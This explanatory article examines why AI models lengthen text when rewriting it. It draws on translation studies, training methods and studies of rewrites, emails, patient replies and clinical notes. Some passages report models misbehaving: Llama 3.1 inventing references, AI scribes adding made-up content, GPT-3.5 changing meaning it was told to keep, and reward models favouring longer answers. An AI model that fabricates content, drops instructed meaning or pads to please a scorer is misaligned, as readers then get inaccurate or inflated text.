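# Why AI models often lengthen text when they reformulate it

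## What counts as padding when a model reformulates a text?

People often use chat models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to reply to users, to turn notes into emails, records into letters, and rough drafts into cleaner ones. The new version is often longer than the original. Some of the extra words help the reader, but a word count alone can't show which ones.

In *LLM Inflation* (2025), the software researcher Laurence Tratt gives an invented example. Bob needs a new computer and has to submit a four-paragraph business case to get one. He asks a chat model for four paragraphs on why he needs to replace his old, slow computer, and copies the answer into an email. His manager finds the prose dense and asks a model to reduce the email to one sentence. The model answers that the sender needs a new computer because the current one is old and slow and makes him unproductive.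 The manager approves the request. Tratt reports having seen this pattern several times, in very different settings.

Bob's request to the model is 21 words long, and the manager's summary is 18 words long with nearly the same content. A short summary doesn't prove padding by itself, since a good forty-page report can also be summarized in a sentence. The four paragraphs count as padding because the summary matches what Bob typed and was enough for the decision. Bob asked for four paragraphs because his employer demanded them, and Tratt accordingly blames the people who reward length, not the tool. The example therefore illustrates padding well but is poor evidence that models pad text without being asked.

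A reformulation is a new version of a text that should carry the same content in different words or another format. Its length ratio is its length divided by that of the source, so a ratio above 1 means the text has expanded. Length can be measured in words or tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes), as long as the unit is the same for both texts. Padding is added text that gives the intended reader no information, clarity or courtesy that the task called for.

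The length ratio can't determine whether a rewrite is padded, because that is a judgement about the reader. A rewrite can be twice as long as its source without any padding. One that replaces half of the source's content with equally long pleasantries has a ratio of 1 but is badly padded.

Padding is added text that the new format doesn't require and that doesn't help the reader understand. An email needs a greeting, for example, and a bullet such as "Room 204" needs a verb when it becomes a sentence. Other additions help a reader who knows less than the source's writer, by defining an abbreviation or using a word like "because" or "so" to show how two ideas are connected. What counts as padding depends on the reader, so a definition that a newcomer needs is padding in a message to the person who coined the term.

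### What human translators add

People lengthen texts too. One way translators do this is by stating something that the original left its readers to work out, which translation scholars have called explicitation since 1958. Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, hypothesized that interpreting the source, which a translator must do before rewriting it, might make the translation more redundant than the original and add more explicit links between its parts, beyond what the difference between the two languages would explain. Pym (2005), in *Explaining explicitation*, counted the general idea among the few apparent discoveries of translation studies. If this idea is right, some lengthening comes from rewriting itself, whether a person or a model does it.

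Séguinot (1988), in *Pragmatics and the Explicitation Hypothesis*, accepted the central idea but not the evidence for it. The higher word counts of French translations, for example, mostly reflect well-known stylistic differences between the languages. Séguinot also objected that explicit text need not be redundant, and proposed a strict test under which an addition counts as explicitation only if a correct but less explicit version was possible. Séguinot studied an insurance newsletter and a company report, both translated from English into French. The translators of both added linking words and sharpened the focus of sentences, even though the newsletter's translator was trying to keep the French about as long as the English. However, their vocabulary was generally less precise than the original's.

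Word counts are hard to compare across languages. Portuguese *terminei* is one word, but the same meaning takes two or three in English. In *Using a parallel corpus to analyse English and Portuguese translations* (2002), Frankenberg-Garcia measured translations in both directions so that this bias should cancel out, using five samples of English fiction and five of Portuguese, each of about 1,500 words. The ten samples grew from 15,002 words to 16,097 in translation, a length ratio of 1.07. The ratio was 1.17 for translations into English and 0.98 for those into Portuguese, so the choice of language affected the count more than translation itself did. Two fifths of the net increase came from one book, and that increase is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. A 2009 study with the same kind of balanced sample, which Frankenberg-Garcia summarises in *Compiling and using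 a parallel corpus for research in translation*, again found the translations longer on average.

Becher (2011) argues in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation* that the field should drop Blum-Kulka's hypothesis altogether. The argument starts from four types of explicitation listed by the translation scholar Kinga Klaudy. The first is required by grammar. For example, English "to be" has to become either *ser* or *estar* in Spanish, and the choice gives the reader extra information. The second comes from stylistic habit, as when "our people" becomes the German for "our employees". The third supplies knowledge the new readers lack, so *die Alster* becomes "the lake Alster" for people who don't know Hamburg. The fourth supposedly comes from the process of translation itself, and Becher prints three question marks in place of an example.

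Becher then manually checked English and German business texts against their translations, in both directions, for every place where a translator had made something more or less explicit. Grammar, style or the readers' needs explained all but a tiny fraction of the additions. Translators often added more than they removed. Becher's explanation is that they want to avoid misunderstandings, often have no good reason to cut, and tend to find removing things harder than adding them. Titik Murtisari (2014) continued the dispute in *Response to Becher’s Two Papers on the Explicitation Hypothesis*, replying to the call to abandon the theory. Bakti (2025), in *The development of interpreting competence*, still reports evidence for the theory from different language pairs.

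Additions that fill gaps in readers' knowledge are short and rare. For example, an Arabic translation might introduce Angela Merkel as the former German Chancellor. In *PETra*, Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,000 sentence pairs with such additions and found that they often make up less than 1% of tokens. In *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023) searched French, Polish and Spanish Wikipedia sentences that had English counterparts, and human translators confirmed such an addition in only 0.2–0.4% of the pairs. Both searches concentrated on additions near names, so they will have missed some. Even so, an explanatory phrase here and there could hardly double the length of a text.

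### One note, two emails

When a text is rewritten in the same language, a foreign grammar can't explain why it grew, but the new format can. Becher's practice of looking for a cause also works well here, so we should check whether the format or the reader explains an addition before calling it padding. Suppose Sam has to send a 40-word note to colleagues, some of whom are new to the company.

- Supplier workshop moved from Tuesday 12 to Thursday 14 May
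- Now in Room 204, not Room 110
- Starts 9:30, ends about noon
- Bring Q1 RMA figures
- Tell Priya by Friday 8 May if you can't come; she is ordering lunch

A 70-word email could run as follows.

> Hello everyone,
>
> The supplier workshop has moved from Tuesday 12 May to Thursday 14 May. It will be in Room 204, not Room 110, and will run from 9:30 to about noon. Please bring your Q1 RMA figures (the count of goods that customers sent back). If you can't come, please tell Priya by Friday 8 May, because she is ordering lunch and needs a head count.
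>
> Many thanks,
> Sam

The length ratio is 70 / 40 = 1.75, but none of the 30 extra words is padding. The format accounts for 16 of them. Five are in the greeting and sign-off, and a net eleven come from turning the bullets into polite sentences. The other 14 are for the reader, with eight explaining "RMA figures" to newcomers and six stating why Priya needs to know. Those 14 count as explicitation under Séguinot's test, since the email would have been correct without them.

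The 160-word email keeps all of this and inserts six more sentences, which raises the ratio to 160 / 40 = 4.

| Added sentence | Words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| I hope this message finds you well and that your week is off to a great start. | 17 | Padding: the email already has a greeting |
| I am writing to share some important updates about our upcoming supplier workshop. | 13 | Padding: the updates follow at once |
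| We understand that changes like these can be inconvenient, and we truly appreciate your flexibility. | 15 | Padding for a small change of plan in one building |
| Having these figures to hand will help to ensure a productive and well-informed discussion. | 14 | Padding: true of figures at any meeting |
| In short, please note the new date, the new room and the figures you need to bring. | 17 | Padding: repeats what the reader has just read |
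| If you have any questions, please do not hesitate to reach out to me. | 14 | Padding: colleagues know that they can reply |

By these labels, 90 of the 160 words (56%) are padding. Some of the labels are debatable. If colleagues had booked trains for the Tuesday, the sentence about inconvenience would be a courtesy the task called for. In some offices, an email without "I hope this message finds you well" seems curt, and people there would say the format requires that sentence. Accepting both points still leaves 58 words of padding, more than a third of the email.

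### How a chat model is made

Explaining where such sentences come from has to start with how developers train a chat model. Training usually has four parts, though developers mix and repeat the later ones.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't yet reliably answer requests. Given a question, it might continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

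Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reply to requests. Developers collect requests with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns to imitate their tone, their layout and where they stop. Each example answer ends with a special marker, and the model's own answer normally finishes when it produces that marker. The length of a reply therefore usually comes from the same token-by-token predictions as its wording, not from a separate setting.

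Preference training relies on the fact that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The model produces two or more answers to a request, and people or other models choose the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common formula sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers. Both methods can also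 pass on biases unrelated to quality, such as length bias, the tendency to score longer answers higher when they are no better.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code the model wrote. The model attempts each problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that pass, which makes similar attempts more likely. The method suits tasks with a clear right answer. An email to colleagues has none, although a program can check parts of it, such as whether a rewrite kept the date or stayed within a word limit. This training can affect the rest of a rewritten email only through habits the model learned on other tasks.

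## Do rewritten texts come out longer than their originals?

An email can be longer than the notes it was based on just because of its format. To test whether models lengthen text even when the format stays the same, researchers can give a model a complete text and ask for the same kind of text back. In these tests, models have tended to lengthen short texts and shorten long ones, though the results also depend on the model and the instruction.

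Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had six models improve argumentative texts from three collections. The first, the Microtext corpus, holds arguments of about four sentences in English and German. The second holds student essays, and the third, ArgRewrite, holds three successive versions of 86 student essays. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were two small Bloomz models, two Phi-3 models, OLMo 7B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

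Huber and Niklaus tried five ways of prompting. One told the model to keep the length similar while it improved separate aspects of the argument. Another started from a pool of instructions that included "Make the next argument not suck". The prompt used for their detailed results gave the topic, asked the model to improve the argument, and showed examples of human revisions from three essays, but didn't mention length. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 produced these average lengths:

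| Source texts | Number of texts | Characters before | Characters after | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microtexts | 89 per language | 472 | 662 | 1.40 |
| Student essays | 402 | 1,920 | 1,830 | 0.95 |
| ArgRewrite, first version | 86 | 3,128 | 2,348 | 0.75 |
| ArgRewrite, second version | 86 | 3,464 | 2,512 | 0.73 |
| ArgRewrite, third version | 86 | 4,075 | 2,551 | 0.63 |

Huber and Niklaus present this pattern, shrinkage of about 5% to 37% and growth of 40% on the Microtexts, as the models' average behavior, but the figures come from one model with one prompt. They excluded the two Bloomz models, whose very short, barely legible texts would have lowered any average.

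The evidence on the other three models is weaker than it appears. Huber and Niklaus report that the mean length for four models together fell from about 2,116 characters to 1,779. However, weighting Llama 3.1's own averages in the table by the number of texts gives exactly the same two figures, so they probably describe Llama 3.1 alone. Better evidence that the other three behaved similarly is that all four models merged more sentences when the source was longer.

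Llama 3.1 shortened the third versions of the ArgRewrite essays mostly by merging sentences. It did this about eight times per essay, while it deleted fewer than one sentence and added even fewer. The Microtexts got longer, but the model added a whole new sentence to only about one text in twenty. Nearly all of the extra 190 characters went into existing sentences, which became about 50% longer. An automatic parser also found 55% more places where one passage elaborates on another. Huber and Niklaus suspect that the model was adding detail because the arguments were so short. They didn't check whether readers needed the detail, so we can't say how much of it was padding.

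Llama 3.1 also raised average word length by 18% to 26%, so measuring the texts in words would show larger falls in length than the table does, and a smaller rise for the Microtexts.

Two reviewers compared 20 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the original, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. Both were authors of the paper, and they agreed on only 66% of the texts. They judged which argument was better and did not assess whether the rewrite had kept everything. In a separate sample, Huber and Niklaus found that when an original cited references, Llama 3.1 sometimes added invented ones.

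The students who wrote the ArgRewrite essays lengthened them by 30% between the first version and the third, with expert feedback for at least the first of those revisions. Llama 3.1 shortened every version and removed most of the difference in length between them. The students' third versions were 946 characters longer than their first, but the rewrites of the third versions were only 203 characters longer than the rewrites of the first. The model's rewrites seem to have a typical length for this kind of essay, which the students' extra material changed only a little.

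### Fifty rewrites in a row

A small tendency may be hard to see in a single rewrite, so Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rewrite texts repeatedly. At each step, the model received only the previous output and the same instruction.

Perez and colleagues started the chains from five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments, all written by people and chosen to cover a wide range of lengths and styles. In each chain, the model was told to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which are all old now. Each combination of text, instruction and model was run five times for 50 steps, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

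Texts became shorter on average in chains of rewrites by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer in chains by GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Perez and colleagues took these directions from plots of the lengths and didn't test them separately. Still, OpenAI made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so even models from the same company can differ in whether they shorten or lengthen texts.

A text that gets shorter may lose content as well as padding. One of the starting texts is an angry comment of about 150 words, in which a Vietnam veteran quotes two insults and explains why the person who wrote them is no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the comment was 48 words long. A mention of "disrespectful comments" about the writer's time in Vietnam had replaced both quotations, although every instruction had told the model not to modify the meaning.

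To describe where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues borrowed the idea of an attractor from research on how stories and customs change as people pass them on. A length attractor is the length towards which repeated rewriting pulls texts, whatever length they started at. To estimate it, they compared each chain's final length with its initial length and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

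The slope s is the number of extra characters in the final text for each extra character in the source. If s is 1, the differences in length between the texts remain after all 50 rewrites, and if s is 0, every chain ends at the same length. The intercept I is the part of the final length that doesn't depend on the source.

Now suppose that another 50 rewrites would follow the same line. A text whose length L no longer changes must satisfy L = I + s × L. Moving the L terms to one side gives L × (1 − s) = I, so the attractor's position is

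L = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives final − L = s × (initial − L). Each run of 50 rewrites therefore multiplies a text's distance from L by s. If s is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks towards zero over repeated runs. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the attractor's strength.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that I is 600 characters and s is 0.4. The attractor is then 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 characters. A 200-character text grows to 600 + 0.4 × 200 = 680 characters, and a 3,000-character text shrinks to 600 + 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,800. A second rewrite brings them to 872 and 1,320.

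Dividing the line's equation by the initial length gives the length ratio:

length ratio = s + I / initial

In the example, the ratio is 3.4 for the short text and 0.6 for the long one, so a single fixed tendency can lengthen some texts and shorten others. Testers would conclude that this imaginary model pads if they used only short notes, or that it condenses if they used only long reports.

### Do models have a typical length?

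Perez and colleagues found a slope below 1 in every combination of model, task and text property, so by their definition a length attractor always exists. This test is weak because a model with no typical length can pass it. For example, a model that cuts every text by 30% has a line with I = 0 and s = 0.7, and the formula puts its attractor at 0 characters. To show a pull towards a typical length, we need to find an intercept well above zero and observe the same model lengthening short texts and shortening long ones.

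Llama 3.1's results in *CLEAR* meet that condition. A straight line through the five pairs of averages in the table gives I ≈ 577 and s ≈ 0.54, which puts the break-even point at about 1,250 characters. The line fits the shorter texts poorly, and interpolating between the Microtexts and the student essays instead gives about 1,450. Either way, Llama 3.1 would probably have lengthened arguments of under roughly 200 words and shortened those of over 250. These are rough estimates from five averages after a single rewrite, and they apply only to this model, this prompt and this kind of text.

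A pull towards a typical length fits the results better than the texts' different needs do. Huber and Niklaus asked for improvement, and a four-sentence argument may well need more support while a long student essay needs cutting. But if those needs explained the changes in length, we'd expect the students' first drafts to shrink the most, since they had the most room for improvement. The first drafts shrank by 25% and the third drafts by 37%.

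Rewriting pulls texts only partway toward a common length. In *CLEAR*, the correlation between original and rewritten length was about 0.84, so long texts mostly stayed longer than short ones. In the telephone-game chains, the pull on length was also weaker than the pull on toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), which nearly vanished within a few steps. On a strength scale from 0 to 1, the pull on toxicity was probably 0.24 to 0.47 higher than the pull on length (95% credible interval).

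Perez and colleagues also found weaker attraction when the task left the model less freedom. Rephrasing a text scored between 0.22 and 0.42 lower than continuing one. That comparison pools length with toxicity, positivity and reading difficulty, so they ran a further experiment, telling Llama 3 8B to make anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom brought stronger attraction for every property except length. Their explanation is that these words limit how far the meaning may change but not how long the text may be. If so, asking a model to keep the meaning when it reformulates a text still leaves the length open.

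The study provides little evidence about where each model's length attractor lies. Perez and colleagues found no clear statistical differences between the models' positions, but their test was unlikely to detect any. They assumed beforehand that differences would be around one unit, and the resulting intervals are about as wide as that assumption alone would make them. The opposite directions in the plots are better evidence that the models differ.

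Perez and colleagues ran the chains with two versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B: the base model, which had only been pretrained, and the instruct model, which had also had later training. The length attractor was lower for the instruct versions, which counts against the idea that later training makes models wordy. However, a base model may keep writing instead of carrying out the instruction, so the lower attractor could mean that the instruct versions had learned when to stop, not that they wrote more concisely. The comparison also covers only two pairs of models, all of them now old, and doesn't separate the effects of the different stages of later training.

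### When the wording settles down

Two newer studies of repeated paraphrasing focus on wording rather than length, but they help with the question of a typical length. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, and had four of those models do the same with Chinese sentences. The texts soon fell into two-step cycles, in which each version closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

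Wang and colleagues measured how much the versions differed using edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, as a share of the text's length. English versions two rounds apart differed by an average of 17% for GPT-4o-mini and 40% for Llama 3 70B. Any difference in length adds to the edit distance, because the extra characters count as insertions or deletions. So texts whose wording has nearly stopped changing must also have nearly stopped changing in length.

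Repeatedly paraphrased texts needn't all settle at the same length. In an example from the paper, a 123-word paragraph about why Australia is the best country in the world has 122 words after seven paraphrases. Some words have been replaced by longer ones ("pay" became "compensation"), and the claim about Australia has softened to "one of the most remarkable places on Earth". If most texts also settle near their original length, plain paraphrasing hardly moves them towards a common length. One example can't establish that, but it is consistent with the weaker attraction that Perez and colleagues found for rephrasing.

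Rephrasing a very short text can give quite different results. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. One sentence was "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5 7B kept it at five words, alternating between "begin" and "start". Llama 3.1 8B expanded it to 10 words by the second round, 22 by the fifth and 36 by the fiftieth, 7.2 times the original length. By then the model had added that the prologue supplies background, introduces the setting and gives later events "a solid foundation" from which to follow logically. Nearly all of the added text describes what prologues do in general, which is padding for a reader who knows the word.

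The prompt may have contributed to the lengthening. Geng and colleagues told the models to preserve all of the original meaning and context and not to write an introduction or a summary, but they didn't forbid additions within the sentence. A phrase added in one round then becomes part of the meaning that the next round has to preserve, so additions can accumulate.

Chance also played a part in the growth, which happened when the model drew each token at random according to its probabilities, as chat models usually do. When Geng and colleagues made the same Llama model always choose the most probable token, the sentence became six words long and stayed that length for the six rounds they show, alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Reduced randomness may also explain the regular cycles that Wang and colleagues saw, since they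 kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round. When Geng and colleagues used random draws with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds or more of its chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds.

### Single rewrites by other models

Most people ask for a single rewrite rather than fifty, and they use newer models than those in the telephone-game study. The largest set of single rewrites comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), which tested how well software can detect AI-written abstracts as models change. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. Of the 91,953 rewrites they kept, 63.7% were longer than the originals.

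So expansion was more common, but more than a third of the rewrites didn't grow. The percentage also doesn't distinguish a rewrite that is one word longer from one that is twice as long. Abstracts are usually a couple of hundred words long, close to the rough break-even length for Llama 3.1 above, so it isn't surprising that some grew and others shrank.

Small open-weight models shortened other kinds of text. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters rewrite 1,800 human texts, drawn equally from news articles, stories and web pages. The rewrites had 0.80 times as many words as the originals. When the models rewrote texts they had generated from scratch, the ratio was 0.89.

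The second figure complicates the idea of a typical length. If a model writes at its typical length when it is free to choose, rewriting that text should barely change its length, yet the model-written texts lost 11% of their words. They shrank less than the human texts, as expected if rewriting pulls text towards the model's usual length. But these models seem to have cut text when rewriting, whoever had written it. A model's typical length may be different for writing and rewriting.

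*Cocktail* is a collection of datasets that pairs human passages with model rewrites to test whether search systems favour AI text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) notes that these rewrites, too, are generally shorter than the human passages, which makes it hard to tell whether a search system prefers a passage for its source or for its brevity. To separate the two, the researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B to paraphrase passages at slightly greater length while keeping the meaning. The resulting rewrites were systematically longer than the originals.

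The instruction can also keep length nearly constant. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), news rewrites averaged only 2.7% shorter than their sources when the prompt forbade additions and omissions. Randomness seems to matter much less for one rewrite than it did over fifty. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), Llama 3 8B rewrote documents at three settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 left the average length about the same.

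## What happens when short notes and records become emails, letters and reports?

Researchers can compare a rewritten essay with its original, but an email based on a few notes has no full-length original. Studies of these conversions usually compare text people write with a model's help to text they write alone. This comparison shows whether the finished text gets longer, though it doesn't give a length ratio. Emails and replies to patients have mostly come out longer, while medical notes and discharge summaries have sometimes been longer and sometimes shorter.

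### Email replies on a phone

In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer nine invented emails on their own phones. The emails were 24 to 155 words long and covered topics such as a school reunion, a lunch meeting and a sales offer. A briefing for each email gave participants the facts for their reply, such as a date when they were unavailable, but not the wording. The model, Llama 3 8B, never saw the briefings, so participants had to make sure the reply included those facts.

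Each participant answered three emails with each of three interfaces. One had no AI. In another, the model wrote the whole message, with or without an instruction from the participant. In the third, participants tapped a sentence in the incoming email and either typed a response to it or picked one the model suggested. A second screen then combined these responses and offered an "improve" button.

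| How participants wrote the reply | Mean characters | Median characters | Mean compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 302.5 | 267 | – |
| Sentence by sentence, without "improve" | 390.6 | 324.5 | +29% |
| Sentence by sentence, with "improve" | 523.9 | 412 | +73% |
| Whole message by the model | 536.1 | 447.5 | +77% |

The "improve" button sent the model a prompt to fix mistakes, add a greeting or sign-off if one was missing, and "make it sound better but you do not change the content", with no limit on length. Replies were 34% longer on average when people used the button than when they didn't. After allowing for differences between participants and between emails, Zindulka and colleagues estimated the increase at 38%.

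The average of 523.9 characters mixes rewriting with writing from scratch, so it doesn't show that pressing the button made a finished draft 38% longer. Participants decided when to press the button, and they did so for 76% of the emails they answered with this interface. Some pressed it before they had written anything, and the model then composed a full reply to the incoming email. The researchers estimate that people went straight to the second screen and had the model create a draft for 136 of the 378 emails.

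The longer replies were no more likely to include the key facts from the briefings. Two researchers checked every reply and found key facts missing from 13% of those written without AI, 18% of the whole-message replies and 23% of those written sentence by sentence. When participants let the model write a full reply without any input from them, 49% of the replies lacked a key fact. After the analysis was adjusted for those cases, whole-message replies were about as likely as unaided ones to include the facts, despite being 77% longer.

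Greetings and sign-offs explain very little of the growth, because most unaided replies already had them. Only 8.5% lacked a greeting and 14.3% lacked a closing. Even if each were 30 characters long, adding the missing ones would lengthen the average reply by only about 7 characters, and the difference is 234.

Zindulka and colleagues didn't categorize the rest of the added text. They thought that the whole-message replies were somewhat bloated and that the elaborate, formal emails mostly came from that interface. One participant found a reply from the sentence-by-sentence interface "too wordy for an informal email". Much of the added text was therefore probably padding, but no recipients judged it. People typing on a phone may also write less than their readers would like, so the unaided replies may have been too short.

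The typing logs give a rough idea of how much a short instruction expands. With the whole-message interface, participants made an average of 147 keystrokes per reply and sent 536 characters, or 3.7 characters per keystroke, compared with 0.9 without AI. They sent 78% of the generated replies unedited, so most of their typing probably went into instructions. The 3.7 figure is close to the ratio of 4 for the padded workshop email, but it only approximates a length ratio because phone keyboards complete words, people retype mistakes, and the model could also draw on the incoming email.

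### Replies to patients

Hospital software logs how long messages are and how much time clinicians spend on them, so it provides evidence from real work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) examines a tool at UC San Diego Health that drafted replies to patients' messages. Physicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply. In the summer of 2023, 52 volunteers were randomly assigned to get the tool either immediately or three weeks later, and 70 colleagues went without it.

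Across 10,679 replies, access to the drafts increased length by 17.9% (95% confidence interval 10.1% to 26.2%). The effect of using a draft may be larger, because this estimate includes replies that volunteers with access to the tool started without a draft.

However, some of the growth may not have come from the model's prose. By default, the system added a notice of about 100 characters disclosing that software had generated part of the message. Tai-Seale and colleagues measured length in characters per reply, and their count may have included this notice. Before the trial, the volunteers' median reply was 214 characters in one group and 276 in the other, so an increase of 17.9% is about 38 to 49 characters. If the count did include the notice, adding it to half of the replies would be enough to explain the whole increase. The notice gives patients information they may want, so it isn't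 padding.

A Dutch study gives a clearer comparison because it measured the drafts as well as the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at an academic hospital sent between March and June 2024. GPT-4 had drafted an answer to each message. The table gives medians, and a draft counts as kept if at least 10% of its wording matched the clinician's reply on a standard overlap score.

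| | Started from blank | Started from the draft but kept little | Started from the draft and kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Words in the draft | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |
| Seconds before starting to reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds spent writing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 171 | 153 |

Replies that kept the model's draft were about 60% longer than those written from scratch (54 words against 34). Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used it for questions that needed longer answers. Comparing the draft and the reply to the same messages avoids that problem. When clinicians wrote from scratch, the model had drafted 49 words and they sent 34. This suggests that the model wrote more than they thought necessary, though it covers only messages for which they didn't use the draft.

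Clinicians who kept a draft hardly shortened it. Even the longest quarter of these drafts, with a median of 100 words, became replies of 91 words. Because reviewers tend to keep most of a draft's length, an assistant can lengthen correspondence even when a person reviews every message.

Reading the draft used up the time clinicians saved on typing. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept the draft took 19 seconds longer to begin writing than those who started from a blank reply, then spent 14 seconds less writing. The difference in total time wasn't statistically significant. In San Diego, clinicians took 21.8% longer to start a reply, and their writing time didn't change significantly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts and likewise describes them as generally longer than clinicians' own replies, with inconsistent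 time savings.

The drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues quote contain courtesies and general advice. One 103-word draft told a patient with a sore elbow where any test results would appear and suggested booking another appointment to discuss other concerns. The physician cut both points and replied in 59 words, with a definite opinion on whether X-rays would help. Another physician kept all the pleasantries in a 160-word draft, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand, and added a concern about a drug dose, which brought the reply to 173 words.

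An AI-drafted reply could be friendly without meeting the patient's need. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality of Generative Artificial Intelligence Replies to Primary Care Patient Portal Messages* (2025), reviewers counted rapport as a strength in 51% of 139 drafts answering general messages. Among 62 drafts about clerical matters, they counted information delivery as a weakness in 53% and a strength in 8%.

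Clinicians add courtesies too. In the one exchange that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print, the model drafted 38 words (counted in the English translation) about when to send a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The clinician sent 80 words, 34 of which expressed sympathy, wished the patient well or invited questions. Such words may well matter more to a patient who has been ill than to a colleague reading an email about a room change.

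### Notes from recorded visits

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. A conversation usually contains many more words than the note, so the model has to condense it. It is therefore more useful to compare the draft with the note a clinician would have written than with the conversation.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes by an AI scribe from the company Suki with notes by physicians who hadn't been at the visits. Both worked from the same recordings of 97 visits, recorded by October 2024, and wrote one note per visit. Reviewers who didn't know which notes were which rated the scribe's 3.72 out of 5 for succinctness and the physicians' 4.40. They also rated the scribe's notes as more thorough (4.22 against 3.80), so at least some of the extra text was content.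 But they reported made-up content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The succinctness scores are ratings rather than word counts, and some of the researchers worked for Suki.

Logs of real notes show both small increases and small decreases in length. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (2025), the average length of 92 clinicians' documents rose 5%, from 4,326 characters to 4,548, after the clinicians started using an AI scribe. They still spent less time on notes, 5.3 minutes per appointment instead of 6.2.

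Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 visits to a Stanford emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. Notes written with Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, averaged 9,442 characters, compared with 11,087 for notes written without it. Physicians decided when to use the scribe, and they used it more for younger and less urgent patients, whose notes tend to be shorter. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap from 1,645 characters to 690, about 6% of an average note without the scribe. Other differences between the patients could explain some of the remaining gap.

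A shorter note doesn't prove that the AI scribe writes concisely, because its wordy paragraph may have replaced an even longer one that the doctor would have copied from an earlier note. Doctors often copy text this way. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found copied text in 18.3% of conventional notes from 14 emergency departments and in 9.4% of those written with a scribe.

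Local habits also affect note length far more than the scribes did. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), the finished notes had a median of 203 words. Stanford's notes, which combine the scribe's text with templates and other material, had a median of more than 8,600 characters, or roughly 1,400 words. Because note length varies so much between emergency departments, a change of 5% or 6% is weak evidence about whether a model pads text.

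Clinicians' edits give a better idea of what is wrong with the drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 314 drafted sections with the versions 73 clinicians filed. The clinicians merged duplicate passages, removed boilerplate and often shortened detailed accounts of a patient's social circumstances. They also added doses, timings and findings their specialties required. They made 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), one clinician called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy", and several complained of redundancy, unimportant detail or repeated plans.

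A draft can therefore be too long and still leave out something important. If clinicians add what is missing without cutting the surplus, the note gets longer. The emergency doctors whose notes had a median of 203 words seem to have worked this way. They started from drafts of 168 words, typically added 50 and deleted none. Their drafts may have had little to cut, or they may have found adding easier than removing, as Becher's translators tended to.

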